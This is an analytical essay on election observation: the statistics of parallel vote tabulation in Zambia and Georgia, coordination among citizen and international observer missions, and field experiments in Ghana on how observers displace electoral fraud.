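The margin of error depends mainly on the number of stations in the sample, and much less on their share of the total. CCMG sampled 1,500 stations in 2021, when Zambia had 12,152, and again in 2026, when it had 13,529. Sampling 1,500 stations when they are a ninth of the total makes the margin only about 6 per cent narrower than sampling 1,500 from an unlimited number.

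CCMG's margin of error for President Hakainde Hichilema's vote share in 2026 was ±1.7 points. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 30 points, which is plausible because the country's regions vote so differently. Officials at one station in Southern Province counted 645 of 649 valid votes for him, while CCMG estimated his share in the constituency of Lusangazi Central at 33 per cent.

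The calculation uses the station, not the voter, as its unit because voters at the same station tend to resemble one another, so each additional voter there adds little information. The sampled stations had 964,162 registered voters, of whom roughly 516,000 voted if turnout was 53.5 per cent. If CCMG had drawn that many voters individually from the whole country, the margin would have been about ±0.14 points, one twelfth of the real margin.

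Missing reports can cause a larger error than a small sample does. ISFED heard from 96.1 per cent of its observers. If Georgia's ruling party had done 20 percentage points better or worse at the missing stations than at those that reported, ISFED's estimate of the party's vote share would have been off by about 0.8 points, more than its stated margin of ±0.7. CCMG had results from 1,491 of its 1,500 stations in 2026, so the same difference would have moved its estimate by about 0.1 points.

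### Pooling samples and picking stations by hand

Two groups that have each drawn a random sample can combine their results. If each has 750 stations and both record the same official figures, the average of their estimates has a margin of about ±1.0, the same as for one group with 1,500 observers. The groups do not need to coordinate their draws. In a country with 13,529 stations, the two samples would share about 42 by chance. This overlap barely reduces precision, and it lets the groups check whether their observers reported the same numbers.

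Before pooling, the groups can also compare their separate estimates. If each has a margin of error of ±1.4 points, two sound estimates should differ by no more than about two points 95 per cent of the time. A larger gap suggests that one group has made a mistake.

Hand-picked stations do not have this property, however many there are. If a candidate has 60 per cent support at town stations, which are 40 per cent of the total, and 45 per cent at rural stations, the true national share is 51 per cent. If observers go to 5,000 stations, 70 per cent of them in towns, the average is 55.5 per cent. With s at 20, the formula would give a margin of only about half a point, although the estimate is 4.5 points too high. Adding more stations chosen in the same way would narrow the margin without reducing the error.

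Analysts can reweight the data if they know that towns are over-represented, but they cannot correct for differences they have not measured, such as honest officials tending to be more welcoming to observers.

A party's tally has a similar weakness. Mundubile said that his figures came from stations and totalling centres nationwide, according to allAfrica, and CCMG found his party's agents at 88 per cent of counts. Even if every voter at the other 12 per cent of stations had chosen Hichilema, CCMG's central estimate implies that Mundubile trailed him by 48 per cent to 50 per cent where he had agents, assuming stations of equal size. Gaps in his party's coverage alone therefore probably cannot explain his claim. He made it the day after the vote, and the first stations to report are not a random sample either.

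### What the sample found in Zambia

CCMG's 2021 and 2026 tabulations used samples of the same size, with opposite results. Georgia's 2020 tabulation is the third case here.

| | Zambia 2021 | Zambia 2026 | Georgia 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | CCMG, a church coalition | CCMG | ISFED, a single organisation |
| Scale | 1,500 stations | 1,500 stations | About 1,000 station observers |
| Reports received | Over 99% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
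| Estimated range for the winner | 57.7–60.5% | 54.3–57.7% | 45.1–46.5%, corrected to 46.9–48.3% |
| Official result | 59.4% | 60.5% | 48.2% |

In 2026 official turnout was 57.2 per cent, while CCMG estimated 53.5 per cent. With 8,786,300 registered voters, the difference is about 330,000 ballots. If all of them were votes for Hichilema, they would raise CCMG's estimate of his share from 56 to about 59 per cent. That would explain most of the difference from his official share of 60.5 per cent, and sampling error could just about explain the rest.

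CCMG traced the excess to 30 constituencies by comparing official turnout in each constituency with its own estimate. Constituency estimates are harder to make than a national one because each constituency had fewer than seven sampled stations on average, and their margins of error ran from ±2 to ±11 points. With 226 constituencies, chance alone would put about six official figures above the upper limit of the margin, so CCMG listed only those more than ten points above it. Turnout had risen by an average of six points since 2021 in the 30 listed constituencies, while it had fallen by 15 in the other 196.

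Station-level records were available for four constituencies, and they make the picture more complicated.

| Constituency | Sampled stations with records | Stations where the ruling party's votes rose at the tally centre | Official turnout | CCMG's turnout estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufwanyama East | 6 | 6 | 91% | 60% ± 9 |
| Lufwanyama West | 4 | 2 | 81% | 44% ± 5 |
| Kalomo Central | 5 | 2 | Not on the list of 30 | Not published |
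| Mongu Central | 9 | 0 | 90% | 56% ± 5 |

Kalomo Central passed the turnout test even though the ruling party had gained 163 votes at one sampled station and 170 at another. (CCMG's statement gives the first figure as 113 in its text and 163 in its annex, but only 163 reproduces the published average of 178.) The figure of thirty may be an underestimate because smaller additions do not trigger the test.

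The result in Mongu Central is stranger, because all nine sampled stations matched the tally centre's records, yet official turnout was 34 points above the estimate. To raise turnout that far without exceeding 100 per cent anywhere, someone would have had to alter the figures for about three quarters of the stations. A random sample of nine would almost never miss all of them. Whoever added the votes may have avoided stations with monitors, who had been visible all day, or may have changed the constituency's total without changing the station figures. CCMG does not discuss the contrast in its statement. Publishing results for every station, as CCMG has asked the electoral commission to do, would probably settle the question.

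The votes changed at the totalling centres, where coverage had thinned. EU observers saw fewer party agents and citizen observers there after the commission suspended counting for six hours on 14 August, according to The Brussels Times' *Disruptions mar Zambia’s election counting as EU flags tabulation flaws*. Most people the mission spoke to found the heavy military presence at the centres intimidating. CCMG's statements give the number of monitors it had at polling stations, but not at the 226 totalling centres.

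The extra votes did not change the winner, but they could affect parliament, because Zambia's new proportional seats depend on the presidential vote. Challenging the result in court was difficult because the constitution allowed seven days for a petition after the declaration on 18 August, and the government closed the courts from 24 to 27 August, citing security. The human rights lawyer Linda Kasonde says she emailed a petition to the chief justice in time, but officials said none had arrived. allAfrica's *How Zambia Defeated an Election Petition Without Ever Arguing the Case* (2026) relies largely on her account.

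### The wrong formula in Georgia

On 1 November 2020, the day after Georgia's election, ISFED estimated the ruling Georgian Dream party's share of the vote at 45.8 per cent, plus or minus 0.7. The official figure was 48.2 per cent. By CCMG's rule, that gap would have been evidence of manipulation. Opposition parties used ISFED's numbers for weeks as proof that the authorities had fabricated the result, according to Agenda.ge's *ISFED chair resigns following error in parallel vote count data* (2020).

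The observers' data were sound, but the formula counted invalid ballots along with votes for parties, so every party's share came out too low. ISFED had put invalid ballots at 3.5 per cent. Dividing the opposition United National Movement's 26.4 per cent by 0.965 gives the corrected figure of 27.4 per cent. Georgian Dream's share rose to 47.6 per cent, with a range that included the official result.

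ISFED said that the correction altered the figures insignificantly and did not change the number of seats. It was right about the seats, but the method is meant to test whether an official number is believable, and the correction reversed that conclusion.

ISFED's correction came 40 days after its first estimate, and both sides attacked the organisation. OC Media's *Georgian election watchdog in hot water over parallel vote count error* (2020) reports that a Georgian Dream leader accused it of hiding "fraud", while opposition supporters alleged that it had sold out or given in to pressure. The chair, Elene Nizharadze, resigned in December. In January, under new management, ISFED re-examined the station records behind another contested claim, that 8 per cent of stations had discrepancies between ballots and signatures.

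Sergi Kapanadze, an opposition politician, argued that a tabulation would in any case miss ballot stuffing, repeat voting and intimidation. He had a point, because the estimate is based on each station's count, which includes any stuffed ballots. But observers who stay all day also record how the voting is conducted. ISFED's observers had reported stations with more ballots than signatures, a possible sign of stuffing, and ISFED calculated that the effect on the result could not exceed 4.1 per cent. Neither the tabulation nor these observations can detect intimidation in the weeks before the vote.

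### One coalition or several

A single coalition can pay for a larger sample and give the public one estimate of the vote, which is valuable when candidates are announcing conflicting totals. Its steering committee can also assign members to remote polling stations that nobody would volunteer to visit, which solves the free-rider problem among them.

The Georgian error shows the danger of relying on a single estimate. If two groups had each taken half of ISFED's sample and used their own software, each would have had a margin of about ±1.0 points for Georgian Dream, and a gap of more than 1.4 points between their estimates would have been suspicious. The formula error was 1.8 points, so the comparison would more likely than not have revealed it within a day. It would not have done so if both groups had copied the formula from the same adviser.

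Members of a coalition also have to agree on the wording of its statements. When Zambia's electoral commission suspended the count, several other organisations condemned the decision "in the strongest terms" in ActionAid Zambia's *Joint Civil Society Statement Raising Alarm Over the Electoral Environment* (2026). CCMG said only that the commission should consult parties and civil society before taking such decisions. It may have used milder wording as a compromise among churches, or because it still needed access to the count. Readers cannot tell which, because coalitions do not normally publish their drafts or disagreements.

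It is also easier to pressure one organisation than five. In Georgia, the ruling party and ISFED's chair were in contact for a month about the data. Nothing in the record shows that this contact improperly changed the result, and the arithmetic of the correction is sound. But people who distrusted ISFED had no second estimate to compare with its own.

On this evidence, two groups would do best to agree on definitions and reporting forms but draw their own samples and calculate their estimates separately. They could publish both estimates and then the pooled one. This needs more staff than a single coalition, but not necessarily more observers.

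### The same donors and the same manual

Separate organisations may still depend on the same outside funders and guidance. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the European Union supported ISFED's 2020 mission. The US State Department paid for NDI's guide. Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that USAID, the National Endowment for Democracy and the British, Dutch and Swedish governments supported many of the groups and tabulations in it. The guide includes a model coalition structure, job descriptions, sample statements and minute-by-minute plans for election day.

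A common manual spreads good practice quickly, but it can spread mistakes just as quickly. NDI advised ISFED on the 2020 tabulation and then supported the audit that found the error, according to NDI's *Statement on International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy in Georgia*. The audit was therefore not fully independent of the work it reviewed.

The Declaration requires groups to be open about their funding and to refuse money that creates a conflict of interest, but it has no rule against many groups depending on one donor. In 2025 the US government shut down USAID, a major funder of such networks. CCMG still fielded about as many election-day monitors in 2026 as in 2021. Its verification statement does not name a funder, so it is unclear whether another donor replaced USAID. CCMG's case is also weak evidence about groups that could no longer afford to observe.

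Thomas Daschle, NDI's chairman, calls the method a powerful deterrent to manipulation in his foreword to the guide by Brothers and colleagues. Manuals and coalition reports can document how observers worked and what they found, but not how officials would have behaved without observers. Experiments that send a coalition's observers to randomly chosen stations can come closer to showing this. The Zambian records give some reason to doubt the deterrent effect. In Lufwanyama East, the ruling party's votes rose at the tally centre for all six sampled stations, even though CCMG's monitors had watched the count at each of them.

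## How international observer missions share one election

International missions have no common steering committee like the one that allowed Zambia's church coalition to assign monitors to polling stations. The African Union, the European Union and the Commonwealth each answer to their own member states, and the Carter Center, a nonprofit founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, answers to its own board. Each organisation decides for itself whether to send observers, where to post them and what to conclude.

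The United Nations can take charge only when its member states agree. It needs a specific mandate from the Security Council or the General Assembly to run or certify an election, because of the political risks. It describes such operations as extremely rare (United Nations, 2012) and says it no longer commonly observes elections (United Nations, 2013).

Organisations of equal standing can make different decisions about the same country. The East African Community observed an election in Burundi but the African Union did not, according to the *11th Implementation Meeting of the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2016) from the Electoral Institute for Sustainable Democracy in Africa (EISA), which also sends observers. The Commonwealth and some others sent no mission to Bangladesh after the opposition announced a boycott shortly before election day.

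Under this arrangement, an election can still be observed if one organisation refuses to observe it. The arrangement also allows forum shopping, which The Carter Center's *Building Consensus on Principles for International Election Observation* (2006) attributes to governments facing difficult elections.

### What a mission consists of

A full mission has a core team, long-term observers and short-term observers, according to ACE Project. The core team works in the capital and includes managers and specialists in subjects such as election law and the media. Long-term observers usually work in pairs in the regions for six weeks to six months. They meet candidates, officials and security forces, send weekly reports, and often plan routes for the short-term observers, who stay for a week or two around election day and fill in checklists at polling stations.

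ODIHR, the OSCE's election office, sends a core team of 10 to 15 international experts six to eight weeks before the vote. A Carter Center team may have only four core members, some with several roles. For sufficient coverage, EISA wants 10 to 50 observers and the Carter Center "16 or more", while ODIHR and the EU aim for over 100. Actual missions can be smaller. The EU's 2004 mission to Malawi had 79 people, including 22 long-term and 51 short-term observers.

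These numbers limit what any mission can see on election day. *International Election Observation and the Role of a Diplowatch* (Stevens, 2023), a British guide for embassies that want to observe, gives a rule of thumb that a two-person team visits about 12 polling stations. Fifty short-term observers working in pairs would therefore reach about 300 of the 13,529 stations that Zambia had in 2026, or 2 per cent.

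If two missions of that size chose their stations at random, they would have only six or seven in common. If both kept to the 1,500 stations nearest the main towns, they would have about 60 in common, and neither would see any of the other 12,000. Avoiding double visits therefore saves little. A shared deployment plan is useful mainly because missions can use it to cover places they would all otherwise skip.

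### What missions can share

Missions can share logistics and security information at little risk to their independence. The United Nations' *UN Support to International Election Observation* (2024), a policy on helping observers, lists other things they could share: briefings, deployment plans, checklists, reporting procedures, findings and debriefings. Observer groups choose which of these they want. The UN coordinates the groups only if both they and the host state ask it to, and neither the UN nor the government may require a group to take part.

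Stevens recommends that embassies observing an election together let one of them draw up a single deployment plan, but notes that they often keep separate teams, partly for security reasons. Each embassy is responsible for its own staff and may not want another to decide where they travel.

A common checklist would make missions' results more comparable, but the big missions already have their own forms. According to Stevens, the forms used by the African Union, the EU, ODIHR and others have more than 30 questions, which observers answer on a phone or tablet. The Commonwealth's form is closer to a memory aid for reporting by telephone. Observers using such different forms can exchange impressions but can't combine their answers into totals.

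Embassies can also cover the period before international observers arrive, when party primaries usually take place, and pass on what they learn.

A joint statement requires the most from each organisation, because all of them have to accept the same wording. Many missions cooperate much less closely. In South Africa in 1994, the heads of the UN, EU and Organisation of African Unity missions briefed the Commonwealth observers and cooperated with them, but the Commonwealth group wrote its own report.

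### What the Declaration asks of its endorsers

The Carter Center, NDI and the UN's electoral division organised the three-year negotiation that produced the Declaration of Principles. They did so because some missions severely criticised elections that others praised as largely "free and fair", which cast doubt on all the missions. Fifteen organisations met in Atlanta in October 2003, and further meetings followed in Johannesburg and Brussels before the endorsement ceremony in New York in 2005.

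The *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005, full text from ACE Project) commits its endorsers to cooperate with one another, whether they send individual, coordinated or joint missions. They also promise to publish their methods, share approaches and harmonise methods "as appropriate". A mission that judges the whole election process must be large enough, and stay long enough, to do so.

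Each organisation decides what these promises mean in practice. The Declaration recognises "a variety of credible methodologies", and the figures for sufficient coverage range from EISA's 10 observers to the EU's 100. It also has no common scale for judging an election, so two missions can follow every article and still reach opposite verdicts. At Johannesburg, African citizen observers and election officials had asked for clearer criteria, but they recognised that the text would not address the issue explicitly.

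Enforcement is deliberately weak. The participants at Brussels agreed that the document would not be legally binding. An endorser that departs from it should explain why in its public statements and answer appropriate questions from the others. The document has no procedure for removing an organisation that performs badly, so an organisation's endorsement is little evidence of how well it carried out its latest mission.

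Endorsers have met almost every year since 2006. A Convening Committee, whose ten members include the African Union, the EU, the Carter Center and the UN Secretariat, prepares the agenda. At the 2016 meeting in Johannesburg, which EISA hosted, 54 people from 20 endorsing organisations and other partners discussed topics such as campaign money, violence and voters with disabilities.

Participants at the meeting also discussed joint statements. Craig Jenness of the UN argued that the international community's failure to agree on common positions had increased the risk of violence after disputed elections, and asked whether observers should take a more unified stance. Participants favoured this, especially on transparency, and mentioned Gabon. The meeting report contains no rule or decision on when missions should issue joint statements.

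Many more organisations have endorsed the Declaration since its launch, although sources disagree on how many endorsed it at the start. The Carter Center counted 22 endorsers at the ceremony and listed 25 by June 2006. UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025) reports growth from 21 endorsers to 54. The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth reaffirms commitment to the Declaration of Principles for international election observation* gives a starting figure of 11, which is hard to reconcile with the other two.

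The anniversary meeting took place in Geneva from 10 to 12 December 2025. Endorsers discussed disinformation, security and shrinking resources, and adopted a statement that reaffirms many articles of the 2005 text but adds no new commitments, including on coordination. The reaffirmed articles include those on mission size, citizen observers and gender balance, but not the pledges to cooperate with other endorsers and to harmonise methods. This omission may be accidental, since the statement mentions cooperation elsewhere.

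### A rival set of principles

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, wants a different text. Its Interparliamentary Assembly presented a draft UN declaration to a council of CIS election chiefs in St Petersburg, according to 72news.ru's *МПА СНГ предложила обновить принципы наблюдения за выборами на уровне ООН*. Dmitry Kobitsky, the secretary general of the assembly's council, said that the 2005 document was never agreed with the CIS and that its countries had no part in creating or approving it. No CIS body appears among the 2006 endorsers, but ODIHR does, and it is part of an organisation that includes Russia.

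Under the draft, observers would not make political assessments in public until the preliminary results are out, and national law would have the leading role. In April 2026 a conference in Moscow founded an international observers' association, which its organisers describe as independent, according to Gazeta.ru's *Эксперты из 60 стран создали независимую международную ассоциацию наблюдения за выборами* (2026). Russia's Presidential Grants Fund supported the conference. TASS's *Moscow, like-minded partners advocate for impartial election criteria* reports that foreign minister Sergei Lavrov welcomed the association as a counterbalance to Western observation. If such bodies gain acceptance, host governments can choose between sets of principles as well as between missions.

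### Who speaks for the OSCE

Two OSCE bodies observe elections. ODIHR has professional staff and does long-term analysis. The Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. In the 1990s it sent short-term observers, almost always to parliamentary elections. The OSCE's *Co-operation Agreement* (1997) divided the work between the two bodies to avoid "overlap, redundancy, unnecessary expense and confusion".

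| Task | ODIHR | Parliamentary Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory visit | Starts it and reports the results | May send a representative |
| Weeks before the vote | Sends long-term observers and passes on their field reports | Prepares briefing books from the reports |
| Election day | Proposes a deployment plan and supplies logistics | Decides how to deploy its own observers within the overall plan |
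| Preliminary statement | Its on-site coordinator works with the speaker | Normally supplies the politician who delivers it |
| Final report | Writes its own and sends a draft to the Assembly | Writes its own and sends a draft to ODIHR |

The OSCE's chair appoints a politician as Special Co-ordinator. For Russia's 2012 presidential election, the chair chose Tonino Picula, a former Croatian foreign minister and a vice-president of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, to lead the short-term observers and deliver the mission's statement in Moscow, according to an OSCE press release.

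This division gave the Assembly evidence about the campaign that its short visits could not provide. ODIHR gained more observers and well-known politicians to present the findings. According to ODIHR, other parliamentary bodies, including those of the Council of Europe and the EU, often join the two organisations and base their work on ODIHR's method.

The agreement restricted ODIHR's freedom to speak more than the Assembly's. The Assembly reserved the right to publish its own statement if the Special Co-ordinator was not its president or a senior official, but ODIHR had no matching right. Members of parliament wanted to leave early, while ODIHR often needed 24 to 48 hours to debrief observers and analyse the data and the count. They compromised by scheduling the post-election statement for the afternoon after election day, which is too early to catch most problems with adding up the results.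 The final reports were to avoid "direct contradictions" without compromising either body's independent conclusions, but the agreement included no procedure for cases where those aims conflicted.

By 2006 the relationship was under strain. Bruce George, a British member of parliament and former president of the Assembly, defended ODIHR in an open letter to his colleagues, *The Future of the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights*. He accused Russia and Belarus of a campaign to weaken the office and said that senior figures in the Assembly were also attacking it. Russia wanted ODIHR's reports to go to the Permanent Council, where the member states meet, before publication. George replied that if the council decided by consensus, a government could veto criticism of its own election. George openly sides with ODIHR, but this objection holds whatever one thinks of the office's work.

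In December 2012 the Assembly withdrew from the agreement. At Armenia's presidential election two months later, the two bodies held separate press conferences and delivered separate statements. Liechtenstein (2013) writes in *Parliamentary elections in Bulgaria a litmus test for reestablished cooperation* that this confused journalists and damaged the credibility of OSCE observation. The damage she describes came from two parts of one organisation publicly competing to speak for it, and she does not report that their statements disagreed about the election itself.

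The Assembly revived the agreement in April 2013. Its secretary general, Spencer Oliver, insisted that the Assembly had "always complied", and François-Xavier de Donnea, who led its review, said it would look for "positive signals" from ODIHR. The day after Bulgaria's election in May, the Assembly, ODIHR and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly issued a joint statement on the vote.

A joint statement prevents confusion, but it does not amount to three independent verdicts. If all three institutions rely on ODIHR's long-term observers and method, they miss what ODIHR misses, and an institution that disagrees is less likely to say so in public.

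### The joint observer group in Malawi

The UN coordinated observation of two votes in Malawi, a referendum on multi-party politics in June 1993 and a general election in May 1994. The government had asked for UN support for the referendum after donors suspended aid over human rights abuses. Observers from many organisations worked as one Joint International Observer Group, which had 300 members for the general election.

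*IFES Technical Assistance Project* (Cooper, 1994) is an account from inside IFES, an American organisation that supports elections. In February 1994 IFES sent seven observers to follow voter registration for three weeks. They went to the Central and Southern Regions because other observers were already in the Northern and Central Regions. Seven people could not have covered the country alone, but this division put observers in all three regions.

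Coverage over the registration period was less complete. The electoral commission extended registration by two weeks, to 26 March, and registrations rose rapidly as the new deadline approached. If the IFES team kept to its three weeks, it left about six days before registration closed.

The group's single verdict was useful to foreign governments because they did not have to choose among a dozen statements. After the referendum, a British minister told Parliament that the government had noted with satisfaction the joint group's view that the vote accurately expressed Malawians' wishes (Hansard, 1993). But a single verdict does not show whether any member of the group had doubts.

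Members kept some freedom to report separately. Observers from the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of lawyers, worked within the joint group during the referendum and the registration period but also sent detailed reports to their headquarters in Geneva (ICJ, 1994). The Commonwealth Observer Group published its own account, *The Parliamentary and Presidential Elections in Malawi, 17 May 1994* (1994). Commonwealth reports go first to the Commonwealth's Secretary-General, then to governments and parties, and eventually to the public. Separate reports preserve an organisation's own findings, but they may appear after the joint verdict has had its political effect.

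The observers' independence was also at risk because the UN secretariat that coordinated them housed advisers to the electoral commission. IFES was helping the commission to register voters and train officials while its observers assessed the results, so criticism of the registration could have been criticism of IFES's own advice. The UN's 2024 policy recommends that, where possible, one UN body advise the authorities and another support the observers, preferably from separate offices. It also bars the UN from judging the election or trying to influence what observers conclude.

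The UN has coordinated or supported observers less often since then. Its policy lists nine cases from 1992 to 1996 and five from 2005 to 2019, the last in Papua New Guinea. The list is selective and omits Malawi's 1994 election. According to the policy, the UN typically helps when there is no other practical option, so the decline may mean that the larger organisations can now run their own missions.

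### Working with citizen observers

Endorsers of the Declaration should make every reasonable effort to consult credible citizen groups before issuing a statement, and should independently evaluate what they hear. Participants at the 2004 Johannesburg meetings noted that domestic groups know the local politics and can send observers to far more polling stations, while international missions have the public profile to amplify their findings.

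Observers disagree about how far this cooperation should go. At the 2016 meeting, Steve Duwa of the Malawi Electoral Support Network asked for closer coordination and regular channels for sharing information. Some participants wanted international missions to help citizen groups write better and faster reports. Others objected that the two kinds of observer use different methods, and that international observers may not be the best people to train domestic ones. Participants also warned of duplication in the missions' dealings with citizen groups, which often have few staff to spare during an election.

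Consultation helps little if a mission reports before the evidence is ready. In Zambia the four African missions presented their findings on 15 August 2026, five days before CCMG released its estimate and its evidence of added votes. A mission could have met CCMG's leaders, in line with the Declaration, and still have published its verdict without the best evidence on the totals. Waiting would also have had a drawback, as CCMG's own delay showed.

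Outsiders can hardly check how well this coordination works. Missions usually publish how many polling stations they visited, and sometimes in how many districts, but not which stations, so nobody can calculate the overlap. Joint statements do not show which organisation wanted stronger wording. The Atlanta meeting was off the record to encourage frank debate, and the report on the 2016 meeting attributes its sharpest disagreement, over training citizen observers, only to "some participants".

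## Field experiments on where monitors go and who pays them

Election observers who choose their own sites tend to go to places that are easy to reach, close to their last stop or likely to have trouble, according to Ichino and Schündeln's *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012). This makes it hard to measure the observers' effect. Suppose that without observers, fraud would occur at 20 per cent of polling stations in tense towns and 5 per cent elsewhere, and that an observer halves the risk. If every observer goes to a tense town, they will find fraud at 10 per cent of their stations, twice the rate elsewhere, and will seem to have made things worse. If they all go to quiet places near good roads, they will seem effective even if they prevent nothing.

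Random assignment removes this problem, because observed and unobserved stations then differ only by chance before the observers arrive. Parties can still react to the observers, however. If activists move false votes from an observed station to a neighbouring one, the observed station looks cleaner but the total number of false votes hardly changes. Two experiments in Ghana tested for this displacement.

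### Voter registration in 2008

Ghana's Electoral Commission expected about 800,000 new voters when it opened registration in the summer of 2008, but it registered nearly two million. Some people who had lost their voter cards registered again by mistake. The two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally.

The citizen observer coalition CODEO let Ichino and Schündeln randomise where some of its observers would go. In four regions, they grouped constituencies by the parties' 2004 results and drew one constituency from each group to receive observers and two to go without, giving 13 with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they randomly chose 77 of the 276 electoral areas for unannounced visits. They could then compare areas within a constituency to see what happens where observers go, and compare constituencies to see whether the total changes.

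The outcome was growth in the number of registered voters between 2004 and 2008, which averaged about 26 per cent across all 868 electoral areas. The 95 per cent intervals here are calculated from Ichino and Schündeln's standard errors. Growth was 3.5 percentage points lower in observed areas than in unobserved areas of the same constituency (interval 0.1 to 6.9). But each observed area within 5 kilometres raised growth in an unobserved area by 2.7 points (1.1 to 4.3). Having observers somewhere in the constituency lowered growth by 4.1 points, but this general deterrent effect is less certain because its interval runs from a 9.0-point fall to a 0.8-point rise.

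Together, these estimates imply the following differences from a constituency without observers.

| Electoral area | Observed areas within 5 km | Difference in growth, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | −7.6 |
| Observed | 1 | −5.9 |
| Unobserved | 0 | −4.1 |
| Unobserved | 1 | −1.4 |
| Unobserved | 2 | +1.3 |

An unobserved area in the 13 constituencies had on average 0.84 observed areas within 5 kilometres and another 1.3 between 5 and 10 kilometres away. Each observed area in the more distant group raised growth by an estimated 1.1 points. Together, the two groups added about 3.7 points, nearly cancelling the general deterrent effect. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented 4,600 registrations in all. That is about 0.8 per cent of the roughly 582,000 voters on the 2004 registers in those constituencies. The reduction is small compared with the differences in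 observed areas.

Fewer registrations do not prove less fraud, since observers might, for example, have made officials stricter. But officials who reported a visit were only slightly more likely to say that staff had asked for identification (about 60 per cent, compared with 56 per cent of those who reported none). Stricter officials would also not explain why registrations rose nearby, while party agents taking their supporters to another centre would explain it.

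Most of this disappears when the analysis ignores neighbouring areas. The estimated effect at observed areas is then only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. The estimate is low partly because some of the displaced registrations went to other observed areas.

### Election day in 2012

Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, varied the density of CODEO's observers at Ghana's next general election. They chose 60 constituencies in four regions and sampled 30 per cent of the polling stations in each, 2,310 in all. They then randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30, 50 or 80 per cent of its sampled stations, so the experiment's observers covered about 9, 15 or 24 per cent of all stations in a constituency. The observers stayed from opening until the end of the count.

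The researchers used high turnout as a sign of fraud. A randomly placed observer should not change how many genuine voters come, so higher turnout at unobserved stations suggests stuffed ballot boxes or repeat voting. About 4 per cent of stations reported turnout above 100 per cent. The researchers also recorded whether anyone had tried to intimidate voters or officials, and counted stations with suspiciously high turnout for their constituency.

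| Outcome | Effect of an observer, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidation during voting | −7 | −11 to −2.7 |
| Turnout | −4.5 | −8 to −0.1 |
| Turnout more than two standard deviations above the constituency average | −3.3 | −4.4 to −2 |
| Turnout far above the constituency's upper quartile | −4.7 | −7.2 to −2.2 |

These estimates have two weaknesses. Observers reported intimidation at their own stations, while at unobserved stations the researchers' staff asked party agents and officials about it afterwards. At those unobserved stations, an incident counted only if both people interviewed confirmed it, which probably made the estimated effect too small.

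Missing data are a bigger concern, because turnout figures were available for only 1,794 of the 2,310 stations. If constituencies were of similar size, the design would have put observers at about 58 per cent of sampled stations, but 69 per cent of the stations with turnout figures had observers. Turnout figures were therefore probably missing more often for unobserved stations, and the stations without figures may have been unusual.

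To measure displacement, Asunka and colleagues compared unobserved stations in constituencies with low, medium and high densities of observers. In competitive constituencies, intimidation at these stations was 24.3 points more common at medium density than at low density, and 9.8 points more common at high density. In party strongholds, it was 11 points less common at medium density and 12.3 points less common at high density. All four differences were statistically significant. Observers therefore appear to have shifted intimidation to unobserved stations in competitive constituencies, but to have discouraged it even at unobserved stations in strongholds.

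The estimates for competitive areas are statistically significant but hard to explain. If each observer displaces some intimidation, high density should displace more than medium density, but its estimated effect is less than half as large. Only 23 of the constituencies were competitive, and the design assigned about a fifth of them to low density, so the low-density baseline probably consists of about five constituencies. CODEO wanted observers everywhere, so there were no constituencies without observers to serve as a better baseline.

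The evidence that parties moved fraud is weaker. Unobserved stations in strongholds were 2.4 percentage points more likely to report suspiciously high turnout where observer density was high than where it was low, but this could be chance. Two other accounts, apparently of the same experiment, make stronger claims. The conference paper *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud* reports that fraud was 75 per cent more likely at unobserved stations near observed ones. *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a policy brief from the research network EGAP, reports a modest 13 per cent rise in overvoting at unobserved stations in districts with many observers, but very large displacement in strongholds. The later journal article, which is more cautious, also cites an experiment in Russia in which observers deterred fraud at stations they did not visit, so displacement is not inevitable.

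Displacement could also explain part of the turnout gap in Zambia in 2026 if false votes went into ballot boxes at stations without CCMG's monitors. It would not explain the votes that appeared in Lufwanyama East after the count.

### The same observers, spread out or concentrated

In competitive constituencies in 2012, observers reduced intimidation at their own stations, but adding more observers did not reduce it overall. A small example shows how this can happen and why it matters where observers are placed.

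Suppose a country has ten districts with ten polling stations each, and a party adds ten false votes at every station, or 1,000 in all. There are 20 observers, and each prevents all ten false votes at one station. The party then tries to add those votes at unobserved stations in the same district, but it can add only two more at each before the result looks suspicious.

| | Two observers in each of ten districts | Five observers in each of four districts |
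|---|---|---|
| False votes at each observed station | 0 | 0 |
| False votes at each unobserved station in the same districts | 12 | 12 |
| False votes in the whole country | 960 | 840 |
| Total reduction | 40 | 160 |

In both cases, fraud at the observed stations falls from 200 false votes to none, and the gap between observed and unobserved stations in the same district is 12. An estimate based on that gap would credit the observers with preventing 240 false votes, six times the true figure when observers are spread out. Concentrating observers works better because the party has fewer unobserved stations nearby where it can add the false votes instead.

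The ranking reverses if observers deter fraud nearby. Suppose the party does not move any false votes, but adds one fewer at each unobserved station in a district that has observers. Spreading the observers out then prevents 280 false votes, while concentrating them prevents 220. There were signs of both effects in the 2008 experiment, so neither arrangement is always best. Ichino and Schündeln recommend placing observers more densely where organisations expect harmful displacement.

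Organisations that choose their sites separately may unknowingly end up with the weaker arrangement. For example, two groups with ten observers each may both try to cover the whole country by sending one observer to every district. With displacement, they prevent only 40 false votes in total. If both instead choose the same two districts and watch different stations, they cover every station there and prevent 200. If they choose the same five stations in each district, they prevent only 80. The groups therefore need to agree on stations as well as districts. Dividing the country into separate areas would also be a mistake if it left both groups spread too thinly to prevent displacement.

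Choosing polling stations separately can also distort what each group reports. Observers near another group's stations may see more fraud than usual because that group's presence has displaced it towards them. If they do not know where the other group was, they could mistake the displaced fraud for a local problem.

Concentrating observers in some areas conflicts with parallel vote tabulation, which needs a random sample from the whole country. Two groups could do both if one kept the national sample and the other added observers around some of the sampled stations. They would have to share their station lists in advance and keep them secret from the parties. Even then, activists with mobile phones can quickly find observers who stay in one place all day.

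### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

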